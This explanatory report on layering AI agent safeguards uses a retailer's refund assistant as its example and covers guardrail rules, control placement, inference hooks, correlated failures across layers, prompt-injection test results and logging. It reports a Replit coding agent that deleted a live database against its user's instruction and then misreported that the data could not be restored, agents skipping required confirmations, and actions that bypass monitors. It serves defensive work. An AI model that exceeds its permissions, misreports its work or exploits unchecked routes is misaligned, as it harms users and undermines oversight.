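Ravindran and Deochake's scenarios also show why a guardrail may need a record of earlier steps. In one, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each tool is acceptable alone, but using them in that order could send private records outside the company. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from their hand-written program, it still got all 12 single-step scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones.

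### When the policy is wrong

A fixed rule enforces a policy exactly as written, even when the policy is mistaken. The retailer's guardrail, for instance, would always allow a $95 refund on the $38 kettle, because the refund is under $100, is for the right customer and is the first on that order. The retailer needs a fourth condition that limits the refund to the price paid. The rule can also be too strict. If two items in one order arrive broken and the customer reports them on different days, the second refund has to wait for staff.

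Yu and colleagues found many such errors when a model turned policies into rules. One retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Simple checks on the proposed rules, such as whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it, found structural faults in 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

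Other rules are structurally valid but wrong. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should send them. The researchers found the error by applying the rule to records of earlier runs. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

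Sapien's policies failed in similar ways when the model guessed wrongly about the data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel," but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury," so the guardrail blocked a legitimate booking. Ravindran and Deochake note more generally that a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same facts, can be consistently wrong.

The retailer can test its refund rule on last year's refunds before using it. As with its old emails, this would mainly reveal proper refunds that the rule would refuse, so the retailer would also have to make up some improper refunds to check that the rule refuses them.

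### Actions that never reach the check

Even a correct rule has no effect on an action that doesn't pass through the guardrail. The guardscope study by Toyoda and colleagues compares eight positions for a control. The table shows how many of the 15 routes from decision to effect a control in each position could check.

| Position of the control | Routes checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
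|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 1 | The content of tool requests that pass through it |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The same |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, values and session |
| Harness's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
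| Policy engine inside the agent's program | 5 | The values in the call |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes |

These figures leave out routes that a control covers only in some set-ups. Blocking direct network access closes one more route, but without evaluating any policy.

A control in the kernel would cover the most routes, but it couldn't apply the retailer's refund rule because the kernel position reveals the least about what an action means. It would also record activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. The harness's permission system has the information needed to apply the rule, but it covers only a third of the routes.

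Using a gateway alongside the harness's permissions gives the retailer more information about some calls but covers no new routes. A kernel control complements the permissions better, because the five routes the harness covers include the only one that is entirely outside the kernel's reach.

Toyoda and colleagues then built all eight arrangements and ran the same 15 test actions through each, using a fixed script instead of a model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's own log so they could detect actions the control had never registered.

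The harness's permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel control, missed every tool call but checked seven of those eight actions. On these figures, the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not test that combination.

These tests used only four of the 15 routes, and they counted an action as "checked" if it passed a point where the control could apply a rule, even if the resulting decision was wrong. A gateway with a badly written refund rule would count as checking every refund that passes through it.

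Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and found that most were in positions with narrow coverage. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel control that enforced rules on agents. A retailer comparing products should therefore ask which routes each one has been shown to check on a running system.

### Restricting access and asking a person

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also reported, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored.

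Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had access to delete the live database, and no separate check required his approval. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy can't delete live data, whatever the model outputs.

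This is least privilege applied to an agent. The retailer can put it into practice by designing narrow tools. Its refund tool could accept only an order number and a reason, then take the amount and the payment card from the order record, so the model could not choose another recipient. The retailer could also restrict the tool's payment credential to refunds and set a daily limit at the payment company. These limits would hold even if the assistant got around the action guardrail.

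Narrow tools also make rules easier to write. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a call to a tool for sending money includes the recipient and the amount, so a rule can check both. If a tool runs any program the model writes, a guardrail would have to determine what the program does. Reddy and colleagues' retail experiment suggests that it is often best to put a simple condition in the tool itself. A refund tool that rejects a second refund on the same order needs no separate gate for that condition.

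Some actions should be allowed only with a person's approval. In Yu and colleagues' tests, missing customer confirmation accounted for 61% of the gate's refusals in the airline tasks and 84% in the retail tasks. The agent was instructed to get confirmation but still often tried to make changes without asking.

An approval also needs a clear scope. In Yu and colleagues' system, each confirmation covers one attempt. When a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again, the gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used the customer's confirmation. This rule prevents an agent from departing from what the customer approved, but in this case the retry was harmless, and the agent handed the customer over to a person.

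The right person to ask depends on the decision. The customer can confirm which order she means, but she can't authorise an exception to the shop's own limit, so a $140 refund has to go to staff. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the need for approval depends on whether an action can be undone and how much risk the user accepts, neither of which the system can infer from the request. The retailer has to decide in advance which actions need approval. If it sends every $5 refund to staff, they may start approving them without reading.

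The approval screen should show staff the order, amount and recipient from the shop's own records, because the assistant's summary may contain the same mistake as its tool call.

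## Which checks can only the provider run, and which only the deployer?

Only the retailer can build that approval screen, because only it has the order records. The provider has other information that the retailer lacks. Who can run a check depends on who has the facts it needs and who can stop the request.

### What each party has

The provider of a closed model runs the computation, so it has the activations that a probe needs. A deployer, such as a retailer, receives only the finished text and sometimes a refusal code.

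The provider also receives requests from many deployers. Suppose somebody asks ten shops' assistants one question each about making the same poison. Each shop gets one slightly odd question and has no reason to compare it with the others. If all ten use the same provider, its monitoring could connect the questions.

Traffic from many customers also helps the provider correct its filters. For the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity requests to two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, and still caught nearly as many harmful requests. A single deployer would rarely have enough traffic for such a comparison.

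Finally, the provider controls access to the model. It can suspend an account or answer a blocked request with a different model. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 if the request is about cybersecurity, and from Opus 5 if it is about biology.

The retailer has the customer's login, the order and payment records, and its own refund policy, and it controls what each tool may do. The provider receives any records that the harness puts in the conversation, but it can't query the database to check whether they are complete. It also can't reliably tell the retailer's customers apart, because they all reach the model through the retailer's account. The provider can suspend the retailer, but only the retailer can block one abusive customer and keep serving the rest.

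### How hosting changes the division

This division assumes that the retailer rents a closed model directly from the provider. Other arrangements move some of the information and powers:

| What a check needs | Closed model from the provider | Closed model through a cloud platform | Open model on the retailer's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Provider | Whoever runs the servers | Retailer |
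| Patterns of misuse across deployers | Provider | Platform, provider or both, depending on their agreement | Nobody |
| Power to suspend the deployer | Provider | Platform, and possibly the provider | Nobody |
| Customers' identities and business records | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Permissions on the tools | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |

If the retailer runs an open model on its own server, it can add a probe, but it loses the provider's monitoring. When a new jailbreak spreads among other shops, no provider will update the retailer's filters. The retailer could instead pay a hosting company to run the open model. That company would have access to the activations and could suspend the retailer's account, even though it didn't train the model.

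Different companies may manage the same model, even on one cloud. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (2026) lists two options for using the models' fast mode on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic hosts fast mode. A deployer therefore can't tell from the model's name which company runs the filters or investigates misuse, and has to ask.

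The bottom two rows of the table are the same wherever the model runs. The retailer itself always has to check that order 4417 belongs to the customer who wants the refund.

### The same model in an app and through the API

In its own app, claude.ai, Anthropic is both provider and deployer. It trains the model and also writes the system prompt. Other deployers reach the same model through the API, the interface to which their software sends requests, and have to write their own prompt. Anthropic tested Opus 5 both ways, with no system prompt on the API:

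| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: no help with the harm | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects: refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 86% | 99% |
| Conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 69% | 90% |
| Conversations on elections: appropriate throughout | 91% | 91% |

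The largest gain is in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 tended to give long, winding answers, which could overwhelm somebody in distress, and it sometimes speculated about diagnoses. In the app's system prompt, Anthropic tells the model to keep such answers concise where appropriate, not to name methods of self-harm, and to refer people to licensed professionals instead of diagnosing them. Anthropic says the prompt meaningfully reduced these problems.

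The app also refused about five times as many harmless requests. In a million requests of this sensitive kind, that would be 4,700 refusals instead of 900. The results on elections didn't change, so the app's prompt doesn't improve results on every subject.

The system prompt may not account for the whole difference. The API figures combine results with the model's reasoning mode on and off, while the app always has it on. Neither column includes the probes and later monitoring that Anthropic adds in real use. The API column shows how the model behaves before the deployer has done anything. Few deployers would release a product with no system prompt, and the retailer's own could make the results better or worse.

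Anthropic's advice to developers follows from these results. It encourages them to add safeguards comparable to its app's system prompt if their users may include minors, people with bad intentions, people in distress, or people who struggle with eating or body image. For people in distress, it also recommends "robust mitigations". Business customers that serve minors must meet additional requirements in Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic publishes its app's system prompts, so developers can read what the app adds.

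This advice applies to the retailer as well as to health apps, because anyone can write to a support inbox and some who do will be in distress. The retailer's assistant doesn't get the health app's instructions unless the retailer writes its own version.

These figures are from July 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since, including Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. In the Fable 5.2 card, thezvi found that some safeguards results had dropped noticeably, although most remained very high. A deployer should therefore use the card for the model it deploys.

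### Inference hooks

The retailer's support assistant runs in the retailer's own harness, so the retailer can put a check wherever it likes. The retailer's employees may also use Claude in Anthropic's apps, where Anthropic controls the harness. The retailer could install software on every employee's computer, but it can't add its own check between the app and the model.

Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced a feature that lets Claude Enterprise customers add their own check on requests. It launched in beta in August. Anthropic holds each request until a security server chosen by the customer allows or blocks it. The customer could build this server or use one from a security company, such as Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint or Zscaler. The most common use is data loss prevention, which means stopping confidential material from going where it shouldn't.

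Suppose an employee attaches a refund spreadsheet containing customers' card numbers to a chat and asks Claude for a summary. Anthropic's documentation page *Inference hooks* describes what happens next.

The request goes to Anthropic's servers, which send the conversation to the retailer's security server before the model runs. According to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, the security server receives the employee's email address (if available), the app's name, the earlier messages and the spreadsheet's text. A digital signature shows that the data came from Anthropic. The security server can then combine this text with facts only the retailer has, such as whether the employee works in the payments team.

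The server returns "allow" or "deny". If it allows the request, the model runs as usual. If not, the model never receives the request, and the employee gets a message with the server's reason and a standing note from the retailer, which might say whom to contact.

If the retailer has switched on checks of tool calls, the security server also decides whether the model's tool calls can run. Suppose Claude proposes to search the web and send an email. Anthropic sends both calls, with their input values, to the server before either runs. The server returns one verdict for both calls, so it can't allow the search and deny the email. A denial also ends the response, but any text the employee received before the first tool call stays on the screen.

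Anthropic also sends a tool's result to the security server before the model can use it. This gives the retailer a chance to catch a prompt injection in, say, a web page. Tools that run on the employee's own computer may already have acted by then, so the earlier check matters more for them.

### When the security server fails

Every request has to wait for the security server, which will sometimes be slow or down. Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* describes a time limit that the customer can set to up to 10 seconds, with a default of 5. The limit covers the whole exchange, including connection time.

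The customer also chooses what happens when no valid answer arrives in time. Anthropic can block the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open), which is the default. Failing open keeps employees working, but during an outage the spreadsheet of card numbers would reach the model. A retailer that has to keep card numbers out of Claude should choose to block and accept that its staff will sometimes lose access.

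If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and either blocks every request or lets every request through unchecked, depending on which the customer chose. After ten minutes, Anthropic starts sending test requests, at most about once a minute, and resumes the checks when it gets a valid answer. If an administrator changes any of the settings in the meantime, the tests stop and someone has to turn enforcement back on manually.

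Small faults in the retailer's server can matter as much as an outage. If the server signals a denial with an error code, the denial doesn't take effect, because Anthropic treats every error as a failure. Long conversations can also exceed many web servers' default size limits, so the retailer needs to raise those limits before relying on the checks.

Shadow mode lets the retailer test its rules before enforcing them. The security server receives real requests and returns verdicts, but Anthropic blocks nothing and employees see no denial messages. If the server would have denied 400 of 20,000 requests in a week, and staff find that 380 of those were harmless, the retailer can fix the rule before it interrupts anyone's work.

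The retailer can also introduce the checks for a percentage of requests or for particular roles. Anthropic chooses at random on each turn, so the server may check one message in a conversation and not the next. Requests outside the chosen percentage go through even if the retailer has chosen to block on failure. A 50% setting is therefore useful for testing capacity, but it doesn't give half the protection in any one conversation.

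### What the hooks leave out

The security server doesn't check Claude's final response before the employee reads it. The response reaches the server only if the employee writes again, as part of the conversation history. A rule against certain kinds of advice would therefore have to work on the question alone.

The server also never receives images, original files, system prompts, tool descriptions or the model's hidden reasoning. It does get text that Anthropic extracts from documents, so it could find the card numbers in the spreadsheet but not in a screenshot of it.

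The server also can't remove the card numbers and let the rest through, so the employee has to remove them. Sending a corrected copy as a new message may not help, because Anthropic sends the whole conversation for checking each time and the original spreadsheet would trigger another denial. The employee has to edit the original message or start a new chat.

A denial keeps the card numbers from the model but not from Anthropic. The hook runs on Anthropic's servers, after the request has left the employee's device, and a blocked message on claude.ai stays in the stored conversation. These details, from Anthropic's documentation, contradict The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, which claims that blocked data stays inside the company's perimeter. If the retailer's rule is that card numbers must never leave its own network, it needs a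 check on the employee's computer or in that network.

Some activity never reaches the security server. The hooks don't cover Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, or features such as Anthropic's hosted code reviews, which make their own calls to the model. In voice mode, a small share of tool calls goes unchecked. The hooks also don't cover API access, so they don't check the retailer's support assistant. This gap matters less because the retailer can build the same checks into its own harness, where it can also mask card numbers and inspect the final reply.

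Inference hooks therefore give a business customer part of the control that a deployer with its own harness already has. The customer can use its own rule and facts to stop a request at a point the provider supplies, but the provider still decides which events to send. Anthropic has a separate tool, the Compliance API, for recording what happened.

### One supplier or two?

The retailer could buy all of its checks from the company that trained the model. The technical case is strong for checks that need the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probes do, because an outside company receives only text. A provider can also hold every request on its own servers, so its checks don't depend on employees installing extra software.

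A provider has reasons to be lenient with its own model. Unnecessary blocks annoy paying customers, and each failure the provider reports makes the model look worse. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 partly on the claim that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's own apps. The company says the safeguards are just as robust, and both claims can be true if the old filter was blocking a lot of harmless work. But Anthropic benefits from fewer blocks and also decides which blocks were unnecessary.

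Outside testing helps reveal failures in a provider's safeguards. Anthropic hired three firms to attack Opus 5's safeguards and published the one success they had on its example tasks. It also published the unflattering 69% result for conversations about self-harm. Providers can be open about failures, though they choose the tests and what to publish.

A separate vendor has no model of its own to promote, but it gains when customers believe that attacks are common and that its guardrail stops them. The retailer therefore needs independent tests of the vendor's guardrail as much as of the provider's model.

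Checks from separate companies may also make the same mistakes. A vendor can build its guard model on an open model from OpenAI, or train it on examples from another provider's model, and both checks could then misjudge the same email. The retailer can ask which model the guardrail is built on, then run its own test messages through both checks and compare the ones each misses.

The case for a second supplier is stronger for some checks than for others. A filter for weapons instructions benefits from the model's activations and from patterns across many customers, so the provider's version is hard to replace. The refund limit needs neither and can be enforced without an AI company. A second supplier is most useful for a check between these two, such as one for unauthorised promises in the assistant's replies. This check has to interpret language, but the retailer sets the rule and the check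 needs only the text of the replies.

Buying from independent specialists has become harder because larger companies have been acquiring them. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS* records that Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, an AI security company, in July 2025. Palo Alto Networks now includes Protect AI's technology in its own AI security product, Prisma AIRS. Check Point sells the former Lakera Guard.

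These deals reduce the number of suppliers, but different companies still control the guardrail and the model. Prisma AIRS can act as the security server for inference hooks. According to Agent Security Index, Palo Alto Networks also offers a product for developers' computers that inspects the prompts, responses and tool calls of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That product would cover the responses that the hooks leave out, but only for Claude Code on computers where it is installed.

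OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo affects independence more directly. A retailer could now run its assistant on an OpenAI model, check the replies with gpt-oss-safeguard and test the whole system with Promptfoo. Once the purchase is complete, OpenAI would own the testing tool as well as the model and the reply checker. Promptfoo might still find OpenAI's failures as well as before, but the retailer would have no outside result to compare with. The retailer can reduce this dependence by keeping its policy and test messages in its own files, in a format that works with another company's tools.

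## How much protection does a second layer add?

The value of a second layer depends on how often both layers miss the same attack. A retailer that rents its model from one company and buys a guardrail from another doesn't know how often this will happen, and neither supplier can work it out by testing only its own product.

### Two failure rates and their overlap

Suppose somebody collects 1,000 attacks on the retailer's assistant. The model's safety training fails on 50 of them (5%), and the guardrail misses 100 (10%). An attack succeeds only if both layers miss it. If the failures are independent, the guardrail misses 10% of those 50, so five attacks succeed (5% × 10% = 0.5%).

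If the failures are related, the product is wrong and needs a correction:

joint failure rate = *m* × *g* + covariance

Here *m* is the model's failure rate and *g* is the guardrail's miss rate. The covariance is the gap between the true joint rate and the product. It depends on the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and rises as they coincide more often:

covariance = ρ × √(*m* × (1 − *m*) × *g* × (1 − *g*))

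With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.033. The joint failure rate is then 0.005 + 0.033 = 0.038, so about 38 attacks succeed instead of five. The guardrail still catches 90% of all attacks, but only 12 of the 50 that the model fails on. The worst case at these rates is a correlation of about 0.69, where the guardrail misses all 50 and adds no protection.

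The retailer therefore needs to know what share of the model's failures the guardrail also lets through. That share is 10% if the two layers fail independently and about 75% if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying it by the model's failure rate gives the rate at which both layers fail.

### Why the same attacks get past both

Some attacks are hard for almost any system to recognise. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks are crude and 100 are well disguised. The model fails on 9 crude attacks and 41 disguised ones, and the guardrail misses 45 crude attacks and 55 disguised ones. The totals are still 50 for the model and 100 for the guardrail. Even if the two fail independently within each group, about 23 attacks get past both, nearly all of them disguised.

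Similar training has the same effect, because two systems built on the same open model or trained on the same public collection of jailbreaks will have the same gaps in their training data.

Wang and colleagues compared jailbreak guardrails and reported the failure rates of the model, the guardrail and the two together, which makes it possible to estimate how much the failures overlap. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of the attacks on Llama 3 succeeded. The third column below multiplies that rate by the share of attack prompts each guardrail let through, which gives the success rate expected if the model and the guardrail failed independently.

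| Guardrail checking prompts | Attacks it passed | Success rate if independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 16.7% | 22.7% |

All four guardrails did worse than independence predicts, and GuardReasoner let through about twice as many successful attacks as it predicts. The implied correlations are 0.10 for Prompt Guard and about 0.3 to 0.4 for the others. At a correlation of 0.3, the joint rate in the retailer's example would be about 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the researchers sent the same attacks with and without a guardrail, which can't be exactly true of attacks that adapt to the system's responses.

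Layers that rely on different information should make fewer of the same mistakes. Anthropic found that a probe and a separate classifier made more varied mistakes than two classifiers did. The retailer's $100 refund limit should share even fewer mistakes with the model, because it doesn't use the email's text.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser

Developers can measure the let-through share by testing a model with and without its outside safeguards. In a post on prompt injection, Anthropic did this for four models working in a web browser. An automated attacker combined injection techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rates are per attempt and include only attacks that the model encountered. The last two columns divide the rate with safeguards by the rate for the model alone.

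| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards | Let through by old | Let through by improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 77.5% | 14.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 13.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 92.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 95.0% | 17.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards let through 95% of the attacks that succeeded against the model, and the improved ones let through 17.5%. A buyer told only that the model had "a second layer" could not have known which safeguards were in place.

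The shares are valid only if the attacks are the same, or equally hard, in all three tests, and they may not be, because this attacker adapts. The safeguards also must not cause failures that the model alone would have avoided. With roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each rate, the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the old safeguards helped Opus 4.5 at all.

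Anthropic's safeguards use classifiers to scan untrusted text. If the classifiers flag an attack, an intervention steers the model's behaviour rather than simply blocking the text. The 17.5% therefore combines attacks that the classifiers missed with any that they flagged but the model followed anyway.

These figures aren't enough to determine the correlation. The old classifiers may have missed 95% of the model's failures because those attacks were unusually hard, or because the classifiers missed nearly all attacks. Telling which would require their miss rate on attacks the model resisted, which the post doesn't give.

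### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic has since published similar pairs of figures in its system cards, and press reports have repeated the most striking ones. VentureBeat reported that attackers breached Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them "by the 200th attempt" in computer use, where the model operates a desktop by clicking and typing. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.6 system card that these are the shares of attack goals achieved at least once in 200 attempts. For single attempts, safeguards reduced the success rate from 17.8% to 9.7%. A safeguard can therefore stop nearly half of the successful attempts and still let an attacker who keeps trying achieve most goals.

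The table gives both measures for several models, all with reasoning mode on. The figures come from that card and from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July). Each scenario allowed 200 attempts in coding and computer use, and 10 in the browser.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts: alone | Successful attempts: with safeguards | Scenarios breached: alone | Scenarios breached: with safeguards |
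|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 9.7% | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

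The counts for Opus 4.6 are inferred from the percentages, which fit the 14 scenarios in the later cards.

For Opus 4.8, the safeguards let through less than 2% of the attempts that succeeded without them in the browser, but about 72% in computer use. The two tests used different attacks, so the safeguards' quality may not explain the whole gap. Still, a retailer can't assume the browser result holds for an assistant that does something other than browse.

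The browser result also has a weakness. Professional red-teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on other models. Nobody had the chance to revise them against Opus 4.8 and its safeguards, so a determined attacker might achieve a success rate above 0.5%.

A model that resists attacks better on its own can be less secure than another model once both have safeguards. In the same browser test, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on Mythos Preview and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rates were 2.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards let through about 41% of Mythos Preview's failures. One reason may be that a stronger model fails mainly on attacks that are also hard to detect. Another may be that Anthropic's probes, which are trained on models' internal activity, worked less well on this model.

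### When the model alone is already near zero

It is harder to measure what a guardrail adds when the model itself rarely fails. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 faced 2,800 attempts. About 15 succeeded without probes and 7 with them, in a single scenario each time. With the reasoning mode off, successes rose from 11 to 12 when Anthropic added the probes, an increase the company attributes to noise.

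The 0% browser figure comes from 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines probes that check incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the scenarios are a fair sample of the ones that matter, zero breaches in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its headline, though the article notes that the result holds only with auto mode on and mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

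A near-zero attack success rate can also rise sharply when the attacker improves. With its reasoning mode on, Opus 4.5 once had a 0% attack success rate on Anthropic's computer-use test, which left no failures for a second layer to catch. Anthropic then obtained a stronger automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security testing company. Within 200 attempts, it achieved 78.6% of its goals against the same model without safeguards and 64.3% with them, so the second layer prevented only a small share of the failures.

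Newer models aren't always harder to attack. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against either model. A second layer therefore has some value for a deployer that changes models, even if its current model hardly needs one.

How much protection a second layer adds again depends on how often both layers fail on the same attacks. Anthropic says that auto mode's two parts "fail independently", because one checks data coming in and the other checks actions going out. An attack has to get past both, but their failures could still be correlated. Suppose an attacker's delivery notice asks the retailer's assistant to send an order history to what looks like the courier's email address. The notice and the email the assistant would send both look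 like ordinary business messages, so both checks could miss the attack.

Readers could measure the protection a second layer adds only if Anthropic published browser results for the probes alone, the classifier alone and both together. The nearest comparison is for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested in the browser in May with probe-based safeguards and again in July with auto mode. The number of breached scenarios fell from five to one with reasoning on, but rose from none to one with reasoning off. Anthropic may also have changed the probes between the two tests.

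Tests also leave out attacks that their designers didn't think of. VentureBeat reports that days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, researchers at the security company PromptArmor used prompt injection to take confidential files from it. The attack worked even with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

### Few pairs from other developers

Most of these figures come from one company testing its own products, because other developers have published few comparable results. According to VentureBeat, neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 nor Google's card for Gemini 3 compared results with safeguards on and off.

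In a later article, VentureBeat found much the same in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model. Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no number. Both articles predate GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI has published high rates of resistance to its own automated attacks.

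Meta is an exception, though it tested its guardrails rather than a finished product. Its LlamaFirewall combines a classifier for injected text with a model that audits the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that the two together reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. They let through about 10% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, a smaller share than Anthropic's improved safeguards did for Opus 4.5. However, the benchmark is public, and the two companies' tests used different attacks.

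Outside tests rarely measure the effects of safety training and added safeguards separately. Gray Swan built a benchmark of prompt injections with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Anthropic reports that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may have included some, so the results don't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance came from training.

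The retailer can get its own pair by running its test attacks against the model and the guardrail, both separately and together, in a test environment where no refund is real. It needs many attacks, because a model that fails 5% of the time will give only 50 failures per 1,000 attacks for judging the guardrail.

### What stacking costs

Each layer that blocks attacks can also block customers' harmless messages. If four layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, together they stop about 3.9%. If they all stop the same messages, the total stays at 1%. Overlap between layers therefore means fewer false alarms, but also less added protection against attacks.

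Developers sometimes give up some protection to get fewer false alarms. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false positives in production traffic fell by a factor of 15 and the delay shrank, but the number of breached scenarios rose from one to three out of 389. For Fable 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepts that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless work.

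Delays also add up when checks run one after another. If the retailer runs two checks on an email at the same time, it waits only for the slower one.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was slightly less aligned on some measures when the older Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests instead. It still considers the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. But prompt injection attacks in the browser succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 5. A filter meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse could therefore hand a task to a model that is easier to hijack, unless the injection safeguards also cover the fallback.

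More layers mean more settings to get wrong. VentureBeat warns that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, which include safeguards that developers don't get when they use the model through the API. A retailer that quotes the 0.5% for its own API-based assistant would be claiming protection from safeguards the assistant doesn't have.

Some layers stop being worth keeping. Anthropic's coding product used to attach a reminder to every file the model read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after finding that it no longer gave a measurable security benefit for any model in the product. A deployer can find such layers only by occasionally testing the system with one layer switched off.

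A second layer may also make people less careful with the first layer or with other safeguards. None of these system cards measures that effect, but a calculation shows how it could cancel the benefit. Suppose 5% of attacks on the retailer's assistant succeed and the refund limit keeps each loss to $100, so the average loss is $5 per attack. The retailer then buys a guardrail that reduces the success rate to 0.5%, and removes the limit because it no longer seems necessary. If a successful attack now costs $4,000, the average loss rises to $20 per attack.

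Better protection can also lead to wider use. Anthropic says its improved browser safeguards informed its decision to open its Chrome extension, until then a research preview, to everyone on its Max plan. That can be a sensible use of the improvement, but if the extension met ten times as many attacks as a result, the number of successful attacks would nearly double, even with the success rate down from 7.6% to 1.4%.

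## What should be logged, and who can see it?

When an attack gets past every layer, the retailer needs to find out what happened and which orders it affected. Staff can do this only if the system kept a trace, which lets them follow a refund from the customer's email to the payment.

Traces also help with problems that nobody predicted. Suppose the shop's accountant notices an unusual number of refunds for cracked kettles. Staff search the traces and find 60 refunds to 60 accounts that share one delivery address. Each refund was under $100, went to the buyer and was the first on its order, so the refund rule correctly allowed them all. The model handled each email separately, and each looked reasonable. Staff could find the same cluster in the payment records, but the traces also contain the emails, and most of them describe the damage in the same words. The retailer can write a rule about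 shared addresses and use the 60 emails to test it.

The retailer should log the requests its guardrails allow as well as those they block, because a record of each "allow" decision shows that the check ran. Without those records, a week with no blocked refunds may mean that nobody tried anything improper, or that the guardrail was switched off.

### One refund, field by field

A trace for the customer with the $38 kettle might look like this:

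| Field | Entry | What staff can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace number and time | 8812, 09:14 | Which steps belong to the same run |
| User | Customer 530, logged in | Who made the request |
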